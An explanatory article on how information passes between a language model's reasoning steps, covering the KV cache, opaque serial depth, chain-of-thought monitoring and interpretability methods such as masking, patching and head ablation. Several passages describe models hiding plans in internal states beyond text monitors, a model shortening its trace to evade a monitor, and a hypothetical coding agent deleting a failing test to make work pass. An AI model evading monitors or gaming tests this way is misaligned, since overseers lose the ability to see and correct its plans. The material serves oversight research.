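# Monitoring and editing the information that passes between a language model's reasoning steps

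## How does a reasoning model pass information from one step to the next?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on all the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and a sentence or short block of it is a reasoning step. Later steps build on earlier ones. For example, a model solving a geometry problem might work out an angle in one step and use it twenty steps later.

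Developers run automated monitors over a model's written reasoning to catch when the model is about to do something it shouldn't. But information also passes from earlier steps to later ones through internal numerical states, which the model stores for every piece of text it processes and uses each time it produces the next piece. Researchers want to know whether they can monitor or alter these states well enough to detect or stop an unwanted plan, including one the model never writes down. That depends first on the mechanics of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models.

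### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Transformers process tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a convenient example because its developers publish its dimensions. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, and the mid-sized Qwen3-8B has 36 layers.

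The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B, and passes it through the layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so a late layer can still use what an early layer added. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and there is one for each token position.

Each layer contains an attention block and a small feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions in a standard transformer. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software samples one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass.

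### Attention and the KV cache

An attention block consists of several attention heads working side by side. A head lets the current token read stored information from earlier tokens. To do this it computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position. The query is matched to keys roughly as a search term is to labels, and the value is the content behind the label. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, give the standard formula for all positions at once:

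Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V stack up the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of one key. For a single current token with query q, the formula comes apart into two steps:

weightᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

output = Σᵢ weightᵢ vᵢ

The head multiplies its query with each key and divides by √d to get a score, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values. Suppose three tokens get scores of 4, 1 and 0. Their weights are about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the output is nearly a copy of the first token's value. The block then applies one more linear transformation to the outputs of its heads and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

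A position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so new tokens don't change the states of old ones. The software can therefore save the keys and values of every token at every layer in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. Queries don't need saving because each is used only while processing its own token. Operators can also compute the cache for a fixed block of instructions once and reuse it across many conversations.

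Belitsky and colleagues use the same property differently, to change a model's behaviour by editing the cache. Once the model has processed a token, that token's cached states pass through no further layers, but every later token can attend to them.

### Two channels, and how much fits through each

A later step can use information from an earlier one in two ways. The words sampled in the earlier step enter the network's first layer as input, and attention heads at each layer directly read the states cached from that step.

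In raw size the two are nowhere near each other. One token from a vocabulary of 151,669 carries at most log₂(151,669), or about 17.2 bits, and usually much less because most tokens are fairly predictable. For that same token, Qwen3-8B caches

36 layers × 8 sets of keys and values × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) = 73,728 numbers.

The Qwen Team's report gives the layer and head counts, and the model's public configuration gives 128 as the length of each key or value. The model has 32 query heads per layer, but they share keys and values in groups of four, so editing one cached key changes what four heads read. At 16 bits per number, a common storage format, the cached keys and values take up about 1.18 million bits per token, nearly 70,000 times what the token itself can carry.

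For a fixed model, the tokens so far completely determine the cache, so the cache isn't a separate, private store of information, despite its size. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes text generation as a row of copies of the same network, one per new token, where each copy takes as input only the prompt and the tokens from the copies before it. This description can omit the cache because someone with the model's weights and the full token sequence can delete the cache, run the tokens through again and get the same cache back, apart from rounding error. The only random step is sampling each token, and the sampled token appears in the text. After n tokens there are at most 151,669ⁿ possible caches, because there are only that many possible texts.

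"Hidden" here means computed but not stated. For example, a trace might read "let the two numbers be 17 and 24", and the model's internal states at the end of that sentence might already encode the product, 408, which the two numbers determine but the text doesn't yet state. Unwritten information is content that is present in the internal states but absent from the text.

"The tokens so far" means every token the model has processed, including any that the software later hides. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, a study of the KV cache as a form of memory, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) masked an old record after the model had processed it. They found that states cached while the record was visible still held useful information from it, and that rebuilding those states without the record lowered accuracy on questions about the past by 20 to 41 percentage points. Someone who reads only the remaining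 text therefore misses some of the model's input as well as its computation.

A developer who has the weights and a complete transcript can regenerate the model's internal states later and monitor them, which an outside customer who receives only text can't do.

### How much can a model compute without writing anything?

Cached states can carry information only from lower layers to higher ones. The keys and values at layer 9 are computed from the residual stream as it enters that layer, so they contain only what layers 1 to 8 have computed. Later tokens read them with their own layer-9 heads. The cache can therefore carry layer 8's output at one token to layer 9 or above at later tokens, but not to layer 5. The top layer's output doesn't enter the cache, so it can affect later tokens only through the choice of the next token.

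Under this rule, a chain of computation moves up through the layers with every step. For example, the model might compute an intermediate result at token 50 in layer 8, combine it with something else at token 300 in layer 9, and use the combination at token 900 in layer 10. In Qwen3-8B, the chain must end by layer 36, however many tokens the trace contains. A computation that never passes through a written token therefore has at most as many sequential steps as the model has layers, counting one layer's work as a step. Writing a token lets the computation continue from the bottom, with all 36 layers above it. But any information returned to the bottom this way must pass through the narrow channel, which carries at most 17 bits per token.

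Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give the best-known statement of this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by about forty researchers from AI companies, government institutes, nonprofits and universities. They write that the trace is "the only way that information can flow down from later to earlier layers". Any sufficiently long serial chain of reasoning has to pass through the trace at some point.

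Counting layers is a little crude, because designers can choose where to draw the boundaries between them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead measure opaque serial depth, the length of the longest path through the computation that doesn't pass through anything a person can interpret, such as a written token. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, most with two inputs. The circuit can do all the multiplications at once, but summing n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds, because it adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, until one number is left. For a transformer with L layers, vectors of width D and T tokens, the depth grows in proportion to L(log T + log D). For Google's Gemma 3 models at full context length, they calculate upper bounds on this depth of 4,490 operations for the smallest version they analysed and 11,662 for the largest.

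Length hardly matters in these sums. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different rules for the circuit and arrive at a handy approximation for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here d is the width of the residual stream, S is the number of tokens, and the brackets round up. With Qwen3-8B's dimensions, this gives 2,340 for a single token and 36 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,952 at its maximum of 131,072 tokens, which is about a quarter more depth. Sheffield and colleagues add that the figure is the same for an entire session as for one forward pass, even when the model summarises its own context or exchanges messages with other models, as long as it does so in ordinary text.

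The limit applies only to depth, and a transformer can still do an enormous amount of work in parallel. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, distinguishes two ways a model can use its trace. The tokens can record steps that build on one another, or their positions can give the network more places to compute, regardless of what text they contain. Schulz cites experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which models did better when they could produce meaningless filler tokens before answering.

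The limit also doesn't restrict how long a result stays available. With full attention, a head at token 50,000 can read a state cached at token 50 using the same number of layers as a head at token 51, so the model only has to form a plan once, even if forming it takes a dozen layers.

It is unclear how much protection this gives. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result from complexity theory that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve the general problem of planning in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of sequential choice. That result concerns hard cases as problems grow without bound. It gives no reason to think that a plan as simple as "delete the log before anyone checks it" needs more than 36 layers. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, though they think many do.

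### Architectures that loosen the limit

All of this holds for the standard transformer, but several newer designs change it. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times per token, which multiplies the depth of that block by the number of loops. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input, in place of a token, which multiplies the depth of a forward pass by the number of such steps. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that likewise returns its top-layer state to the context. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) gives the lower layers access to deeper results from the preceding token, which standard attention does not provide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no bound in terms of layers, width and tokens if a model can write internal states to a lasting memory, read them back and process them further.

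The question became public in September 2026, when Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* that OpenAI had used looping in part of its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. He also said that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think depth could still have increased two- or threefold over OpenAI's previous models, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4.

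In a looped model, the layout of the KV cache matters as well as the number of loops. If a token's first pass can read what an earlier token stored on its last pass, the model can reuse the results of later loops in earlier ones without writing them out as text, and the chain of sequential computation can grow longer with every token.

### Why read the trace at all?

The case for using reasoning traces for oversight is that the depth limit forces a model to write out some of its reasoning on hard enough tasks, and that people can generally understand what it writes. Korbak and colleagues attribute this readability to pretraining on human writing, which leaves models with a strong tendency to use words in their usual senses. The architecture does not guarantee that the text will be understandable.

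Korbak and colleagues also note that developers mostly reward reasoning models for their final answers and don't grade the trace directly, so a trace can contain an intention that training would have removed from the answer. Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Monitors have caught models writing "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their traces. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the traces were one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct an incident in July 2026, when several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

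The trace plainly isn't a full account of what the model computed, and none of this requires it to be. Schulz builds on a distinction by Emmons and colleagues between traces that the model needs to reach its result and traces that merely rationalise a result it could have reached anyway. In the proposed safety argument, developers first show that a model can't carry out some dangerous task without its trace, then show that a monitor would catch the relevant reasoning when the model does use it. If both hold, irrelevant or after-the-fact passages elsewhere in the trace don't undermine the argument. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) rests on the same premise, and warns that changes in training or architecture could invalidate it.

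The first part of that argument has become harder to make. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more without a trace than earlier models could, and evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Its traces are also less likely to contain incriminating information. In one test, Astra shortened its trace disproportionately when told about a monitor, and occasionally evaded the monitor as a result. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text, and infers that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need no trace.

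Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of its ability to do so much more than its inclination. Researchers disagree about the cause. OpenAI is fairly sure that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over what it writes, while Sheffield and colleagues think extra depth could explain a significant part of the wider drop in monitorability. OpenAI now lists monitoring of internal activations among the alternatives it is investigating.

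### A plan in the text and a plan in the cache

Suppose a coding agent has the job of repairing a program that fails its tests, and settles on deleting the failing test instead.

In one version, an early step of the trace reads "the simplest fix is to remove this test", and twenty steps later the model removes the test. The later steps used the words of that sentence and the states cached with them. The plan was readable in the trace throughout, so a monitor could have flagged the sentence before the model acted on it.

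In the other version, the early step reads "let me open the test file", and the plan forms only in the internal states at those tokens. Attention heads read those states twenty steps later, and the model removes the test. The plan is short enough to fit well within the depth limit, and the cache keeps it available for as long as the model needs it. Every sentence in between can be true and harmless, so a monitor that reads only text could miss the plan until the model removes the test. The full token sequence determines the states that hold the plan, but to find it there the monitor would have to redo the model's computation and know what to look for in the result. This case is hypothetical, and the closest experiments involve mathematics problems, rhyming verse and planted hints, with no harmful plan.

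## How do researchers test whether a later step used an earlier one?

The coding agent described earlier writes "let me open the test file" and deletes the test twenty steps later. Reading the trace can't settle whether anything stored at that earlier sentence helped cause the deletion. Researchers have several tests for this, most of which need access to the model's internals. In the weakest tests, they only observe a run. In the strongest, they rerun the model after changing one chosen route between the steps.

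### Attention weights and probes

The easiest test is to record attention weights, which doesn't change the model. A researcher averages an attention head's weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences to measure how strongly the later sentence attends to the earlier one. A high average means that the head could have carried information between the sentences, but the information may not have made a difference, because the values at the earlier tokens may be close to zero or the head's output may have little effect on later layers. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which sentences matter in a reasoning trace, uses attention to find candidates and warns that the weights don't necessarily show causal links.

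Low attention doesn't rule out influence either. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a small model that works on a number theory problem, with one input position per integer. Its attention heads attended most to the positions for 11 and 13. But when the researchers altered positions one at a time, the position for 31 had the largest effect on the output, even though it received almost no attention. The position for 11 was not among the ten with the largest effects.

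Probes also don't change the run. A researcher collects internal states from many traces, labels each with some property, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the state. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how much a reasoning step mattered to the final answer. The probes worked even on states from before the model wrote the subsequent steps. A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the model's internal state, though the model may never use it.

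### Masking a step

Attention masking is the weakest of the tests that intervene on the model. The researcher sets the attention scores for the chosen tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become zero and later tokens can't attend to them. The researcher then reruns the same trace and measures how the model's predictions change.

Suppose that a head, working at a token in a later step, gives three earlier steps weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Real values are vectors, but let each step's value be a single number: 2, 0 and 4. The head outputs

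0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6

Now mask the first step. The remaining weights have to sum to one, so they rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output becomes

0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.0

The first step had contributed 1.2, yet the output fell by only 0.6 because the contribution of the unedited third step rose from 0.4 to 1.0. Masking therefore measures the loss of one step together with the added influence of the others, and these two effects can cancel. If the first step's value had been 1 instead of 2, the output would have been 1.0 both before and after masking, and the step would have looked irrelevant despite receiving 60% of the attention.

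A large model has more than a thousand heads, so researchers usually measure the effect at the end, on the probabilities for the next token. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the distribution from the untouched run and Q the one from the altered run,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the distributions match, and it grows as the altered run gives less probability to tokens that the original run favoured. If the model gives "delete" a probability of 0.9 and "fix" 0.1, and masking turns this into 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. This is the size of the change only. It doesn't tell the researcher whether the masked step had made deletion more likely or less.

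To score a pair of sentences, *Thought Anchors* masks the earlier one, keeps the wording of the trace fixed, and averages the resulting divergence over the tokens of the later one. These scores are biased towards sentences that are close together. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps of a trace relate to one another as text, found that masking scores predicted those relations no better than picking the closest steps. Masking scores and textual relations can differ because a sentence can refer back to something the model didn't need, but distance alone affects the scores. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) corrects for distance by dividing each score by the average for sentences the same distance apart, and counts two sentences as dependent only if the result is at least eight.

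A high score after such a correction is decent evidence that something at the earlier step affected the later one. It can't show whether the effect came from the step's wording or from unwritten information, because masking blocks both.

### Deleting the text instead

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that splits the prompt, trace and answer into units, deletes one at a time, and runs the model on the remaining text. For each later unit, it compares the average log probability of the unit's tokens with and without the deleted one. This requires only the model's token probabilities, not access to its internals. A linear model turns the comparisons into a score for every pair of units. In the default version, each score is the drop in average log probability. One run scores all the later units together,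 so 100 units need about 100 runs instead of nearly 5,000, one for each pair.

Log probability measures only an intervention's effect on the words the model wrote. If the intervention moves probability between two words the model didn't write, the KL divergence rises but the log probability of the written word doesn't change.

Wei and colleagues compared the methods by deleting the steps each one ranked highest and measuring how far the log probability of the later step fell. They used four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and five sets of problems, and AttriCoT did best in nearly every case. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored between 3% and 19% above the better version of the masking method from *Thought Anchors*. The comparison favours AttriCoT somewhat, because the test, like AttriCoT, deletes text and measures log probability.

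Wei and colleagues also tried a version that takes less compute and works inside the model. It sets the attention on a step to zero in a single layer and rescales the other weights, as in the example above. They acknowledge that this is an approximation. Removing a step would also change the stored keys and values of the steps in between, which this version leaves unchanged. On GSM8K it reached only 35% to 51% of AttriCoT's score. It also skips any layers above the one it alters, so the unchanged keys and values may account for only part of the shortfall. Still, they are where the model would have stored a plan it copied forward from an earlier step.

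In the traces that Wei and colleagues analysed, a step's importance fell steeply over the next few steps, then levelled off into a long tail. The tail matters for plans that a model forms early and acts on late. Steps' dependence on the original problem was high at first, declined, and rose again between about half and four-fifths of the way through the output. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model is checking a provisional answer against the question, but have not yet confirmed this.

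### Removing a head, and removing what it reads

Masking hides a step from every attention head, while head ablation keeps all the steps and removes the contribution of one or more heads. If the model's preference for its original output then falls, the lost part of that preference depended on the removed heads, at least on those inputs.

Researchers test a head by replacing its output, and the choice of replacement affects the result. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Replacing a head's output with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its usual level. The researchers instead used the head's average output over similar sentences with other names. This removes information that varies between the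 sentences, such as which name appears, but keeps what they share, such as the fact that the word is a name. Other researchers use resampling, which replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated text.

Ablation alone doesn't reveal which earlier step a head used. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) tested that directly in Qwen3-14B, which read hospital discharge summaries and reasoned to diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. The model wrote each code one character at a time, with each choice a single token, so Saha Roy could measure how strongly it preferred that token to the alternatives. Ablating eight of the model's 1,600 heads removed 62% of its preference for a code's first letter, while ablating eight random heads removed essentially none. Copying the outputs of the same eight heads into a run on another patient's summary restored 67% of the original decision.

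Some of the 1,600 heads will rank at the top even if the differences between them are only noise. Saha Roy therefore ran the same procedure at points in the prose where the model wasn't choosing a code. There it flagged 309 heads as having a positive effect and 282 as having a negative effect. The final ranking subtracts this background.

One head in layer 30 was active when the model chose between a code and a similar one mentioned earlier in its reasoning, and it gave a third of its attention to those earlier mentions. When Saha Roy blocked its access to those tokens alone, its entire effect on the decision disappeared, while blocking a matched set of other tokens removed none of it. For another head, which attended to the relevant part of the code list, the same kind of block removed 70% of the effect. Ablation had shown that these heads affected the model's decisions, and the blocking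 experiment showed that their effect depended on the tokens they attended to.

It is less clear what information the layer-30 head used from the earlier mention. Editing the mention out of the trace weakened the model's preference, but Saha Roy detected no difference between replacing it with filler and replacing it with another code. The head may not use the identity of the earlier code, and general disruption to the trace could explain the weaker preference.

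The same experiments show that information can be available to a model but contribute little to its later decision. In 36% of first-letter decisions, the model could already give the right letter if forced to answer early, typically seven tokens before it wrote the letter. A different set of heads supported these early answers. When Saha Roy ablated them over that stretch of text, the forced answer collapsed, but the model's eventual decision lost less than a quarter as much. A probe that finds an answer early may be picking up information that contributes just as little to the final decision.

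### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching replaces one of a model's internal states with one from a different run. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, used it on syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", which GPT-2 Medium should complete with C. They ran the model on the original text and subtracted the logit for B from the logit for C (logits are the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities). They then broke the argument by replacing the second B with a new letter, and measured the difference again. Finally, they reran the broken version with one internal state copied from the original run.

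If the difference were 3 in the clean run, −1 in the broken run and 2 after patching, the patch would have reversed (2 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 75%, of the drop caused by changing the letter. In the actual experiment, a head in layer 11 stood out, and further analysis indicated that it suppresses the repeated middle term, B. A result like this shows that the patched state carries enough of the difference between two inputs to change the output, so what the researcher can conclude depends on which two inputs were chosen.

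Unlike masking and deletion, patching can separate a step's wording from its unwritten information, given the right pair of runs. Suppose the coding agent writes "let me open the test file" in two runs, then deletes the test in one and repairs the program in the other. A researcher copies that sentence's states from the first run into the second, and the agent now deletes the test. Because the words were identical, information they didn't state must have caused the change. That information might be a plan, or only a fact the model had picked up from the prompt.

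A patched state can affect the output by many routes. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one route at a time. They had found three attention heads that copy "Mary" to the output and wanted to know what makes those heads attend to Mary rather than John. They reran the sentence and replaced an earlier head's output with its output on a sentence with other names, but only where it fed into the copying heads' queries. Other attention heads along the way kept their original outputs, and the model recomputed everything from the copying heads onwards. Four earlier heads had a large effect by this route. When Wang and colleagues patched all four together, the copying heads attended more to John. This is evidence of a connection between particular components, which none of the other tests can establish.

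*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses the technique to test whole explanations. A researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, feeds a different input to all the others, and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. The paper applies this test to induction, in which a model that sees a word again predicts whatever followed it last time. The textbook explanation involves two attention heads working together. In a two-layer model, it scored 28% on a scale where 0% is as inaccurate as assuming that the induction heads don't matter and 100% is a perfect match. Adding more paths raised the score to 49%. A single path is therefore unlikely to fully explain the behaviour of a large reasoning model.

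### Direct and indirect effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a component's total effect from its direct effect. The total effect is how much the output changes when a researcher alters the component and lets everything downstream respond. The direct effect is how much the output changes when the researcher alters the component but holds everything else at its original value. Ablation and ordinary activation patching measure total effects, and path patching can isolate direct ones.

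What a masking result shows depends on which later steps are blocked from attending to the earlier one. Suppose step 5 states a number, the internal states at step 12 pick it up without repeating it in words, and step 20 uses it. If a researcher masks step 5 only from step 20, nothing may change, because step 20 can still get the number from step 12. *CASE* (2026) notes that masking removes the direct attention path but leaves information that the model has already copied into intermediate states. If the researcher instead masks step 5 from everything after it, step 12 loses the number too. Step 20 then changes, but this doesn't show that it read step 5 directly.

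Both versions reuse the original wording, so they miss any influence that works by changing what the model writes next. To measure that, researchers have to let the model write the rest of the trace again, which is called resampling.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

An ordinary model never trains on traces in which later sentences refer to a sentence hidden from every attention head. Hiding a sentence may therefore change the model's prediction because the input is unfamiliar, even if the missing information played no part. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push internal states outside the model's natural range. Some patching experiments multiply a feature by as much as 15.

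A strange state can also give the expected result for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts a dispute about this, in which Makelov and colleagues showed that some patches succeed by activating a normally dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues questioned how common that is. Matched controls like Saha Roy's help because, if strangeness alone explained the damage, blocking other tokens should have caused a similar amount.

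### Other heads can compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three heads that copy "Mary" to the output, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured a somewhat larger drop on the same task, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

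Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, caused this behaviour. McGrath and colleagues ruled that out as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers while the model recalled facts. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. Later attention layers contributed more, and feed-forward layers that normally suppress the leading candidate did so less.

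Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads in several model families on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found that the repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the contribution that was removed. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left.

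A small effect from ablating a head is therefore weak evidence that the head was unimportant, and ablating the heads that carry a plan may not stop the model from following it. These experiments concern single predictions, mostly in short texts. In a long reasoning trace, the model can probably recover the same information from more places.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that other components take over when a main component is removed. They gradually varied the strength of a main component in four models that were judging statements true or false. Of the 81 downstream components they examined, 52 opposed the main component's signal in proportion to its strength, even in the intact model. Removing the main component also removes this opposition, so the downstream components appear to compensate for the loss. The evidence covers one task and one token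 position, plus seven heads in Wang and colleagues' example that fit the same pattern.

Gong and colleagues take the opposite view, that a backup can be fully dormant and look exactly like an irrelevant component until the main one is removed. On Wang and colleagues' task, the best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing each head's effect before and after removing the main heads raised the score to 0.941. Whichever account is right, a researcher has to disturb the main component to find its backups.

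Models may not always compensate for a removed circuit. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the circuit that four models use to represent whether something is alive, then searched again for a replacement. They found almost nothing, though their search could have missed a backup spread thinly across many components.

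## Which attention heads connect distant reasoning steps?

A late step in a long reasoning trace can read from thousands of earlier tokens, through any of a thousand or more attention heads. If a small, stable group of heads did most of the long-distance reading, developers could monitor that group, or disable it when something looked wrong. *Thought Anchors*, by Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, contains the most detailed search for such heads in a reasoning model. They mainly studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on the reasoning traces of its own R1 model. The distilled model has 1,920 heads, with 40 in each of its 48 layers.

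The researchers took ten problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, choosing ones that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They collected one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Another language model labelled each sentence by its function. About a third of the sentences were calculations, a fifth were recalled facts, 16% were plans, and 14% were expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier".

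### Which sentences change the answer?

To tell whether a head attends to the important sentences, the researchers first needed a separate measure of each sentence's importance. A common method is to cut the trace short after each sentence and make the model answer immediately. When they tried this, calculations seemed to matter most. But this method undervalues a sentence that sets up a later calculation, because the model will still answer wrongly until it has done that calculation.

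They therefore relied on resampling. To score a sentence, they deleted it and everything after it, and had the model write on to a final answer 100 times. They did the same with the sentence left in place, then compared the two sets of answers. Often the model simply wrote the same sentence again in other words, which would make even a crucial sentence look irrelevant. The score therefore counts only the reruns in which the replacement meant something different, as judged by a small model that compares sentences:

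importance(S) = KL( answers when a different sentence replaces S ‖ answers when S stays )

Suppose the model answers correctly in 80% of runs with the sentence and 30% without it, and gives the same wrong answer in all other runs. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

By this measure, plans and expressions of uncertainty mattered more than calculations or recalled facts. The order was the same in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller DeepSeek model built on Meta's Llama. The estimates become noisy when few of the 100 reruns produce a genuinely different sentence, which happens more often with calculations because the preceding text largely determines them.

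Resampling can also show how one sentence affects a later one, by measuring how much more often the later sentence appears when the earlier one is present. In a problem about how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a book, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made the model 32 percentage points more likely to go back through all its steps. Adding up the 4s made a later recheck of the hundreds place 22 points less likely.

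Like masking, resampling can't separate the effect of a sentence's words from that of unwritten information in its cached states.

### Heads that concentrate on a few sentences

For each head, the researchers gave every sentence a score, which was the average attention it received from later sentences at least four sentences away. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives every sentence a similar score, while a head that keeps returning to a few sentences gives those few very high scores. Kurtosis measures this difference. If x is a sentence's score and μ the average score,

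kurtosis = mean of (x − μ)⁴ / (mean of (x − μ)²)²

If a head gives one sentence out of 100 a score of 1 and the others 0, its kurtosis is about 98. If ten sentences score 1, the kurtosis is about 8, and if fifty do, it is 1. The researchers called the heads with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads". There is no natural cut-off, and different analyses in the paper use the top 16, 32 or 64.

The ranking was fairly stable across problems, with a correlation of .67 between the heads' kurtosis on one half of the problems and on the other half. The top 16 heads also tended to favour the same sentences. The average correlation between pairs of these heads was .60, compared with .45 for randomly chosen heads. Most heads therefore seem to share some of this preference, but it is stronger among receiver heads.

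Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and least to calculations. This partly matches the resampling results, although self-checks had fairly low importance there. Across all sentences, the rank correlation between receiver-head attention and a sentence's effect on later sentences was .22. It was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, so the relationship is probably real, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank. A monitor that used receiver heads to decide which sentences to inspect would miss many influential ones.

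A sentence's position also affects its score. A head's weights sum to one, so late in a trace the head divides its attention among more sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences. Late sentences are also closer on average to the sentences that follow them, which raises their scores. *Thought Anchors* gives no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. The researchers looked for signs that position explained their findings and found none, but their only correction for it was to leave out the nearest sentences.

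The researchers also tested whether reasoning training creates receiver heads. They ran the same traces through the ordinary Qwen-14B model, whose receiver heads concentrated their attention less. The most-attended sentences got 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model. The same comparison with Llama-8B showed no such difference, and the researchers call the conclusion "somewhat tenuous". Receiver heads were also more common in the late layers of the Qwen model, but not of the Llama model.

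### Following one answer through a trace

Receiver heads show which sentences attract attention, but not which later sentences use them. To find those later sentences, the researchers masked one sentence at a time. The masking scores correlated with the sentence-to-sentence resampling scores at .20, and at .34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Because the researchers hid each sentence from all later tokens, the masking scores include indirect effects as well as the direct ones they set out to measure.

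The researchers then applied all three methods to a trace about how many binary digits, or bits, the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Hexadecimal is base 16 and each digit corresponds to four bits, so the model first reasons that five digits make 20 bits. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19.

The model gives the wrong answer early on and begins checking it in sentence 12. In sentence 13, it proposes converting the number to decimal first. Reruns had reached the right answer less and less often up to that point, but the success rate jumps once sentence 13 is included. By the resampling measure, it was the most important sentence in the trace. Many of the alternatives sampled in its place led to the wrong answer, including one that began by writing the first digit as 0110, which is where the mistake lies.

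From there the model calculates that the number is 419,430 in decimal, which is between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so needs 19 bits. The model identifies the conflict with its earlier answer, repeats the conversion, and in sentence 66 suggests that leading zeros don't count. Several more sentences express doubt about this before the model settles on 19.

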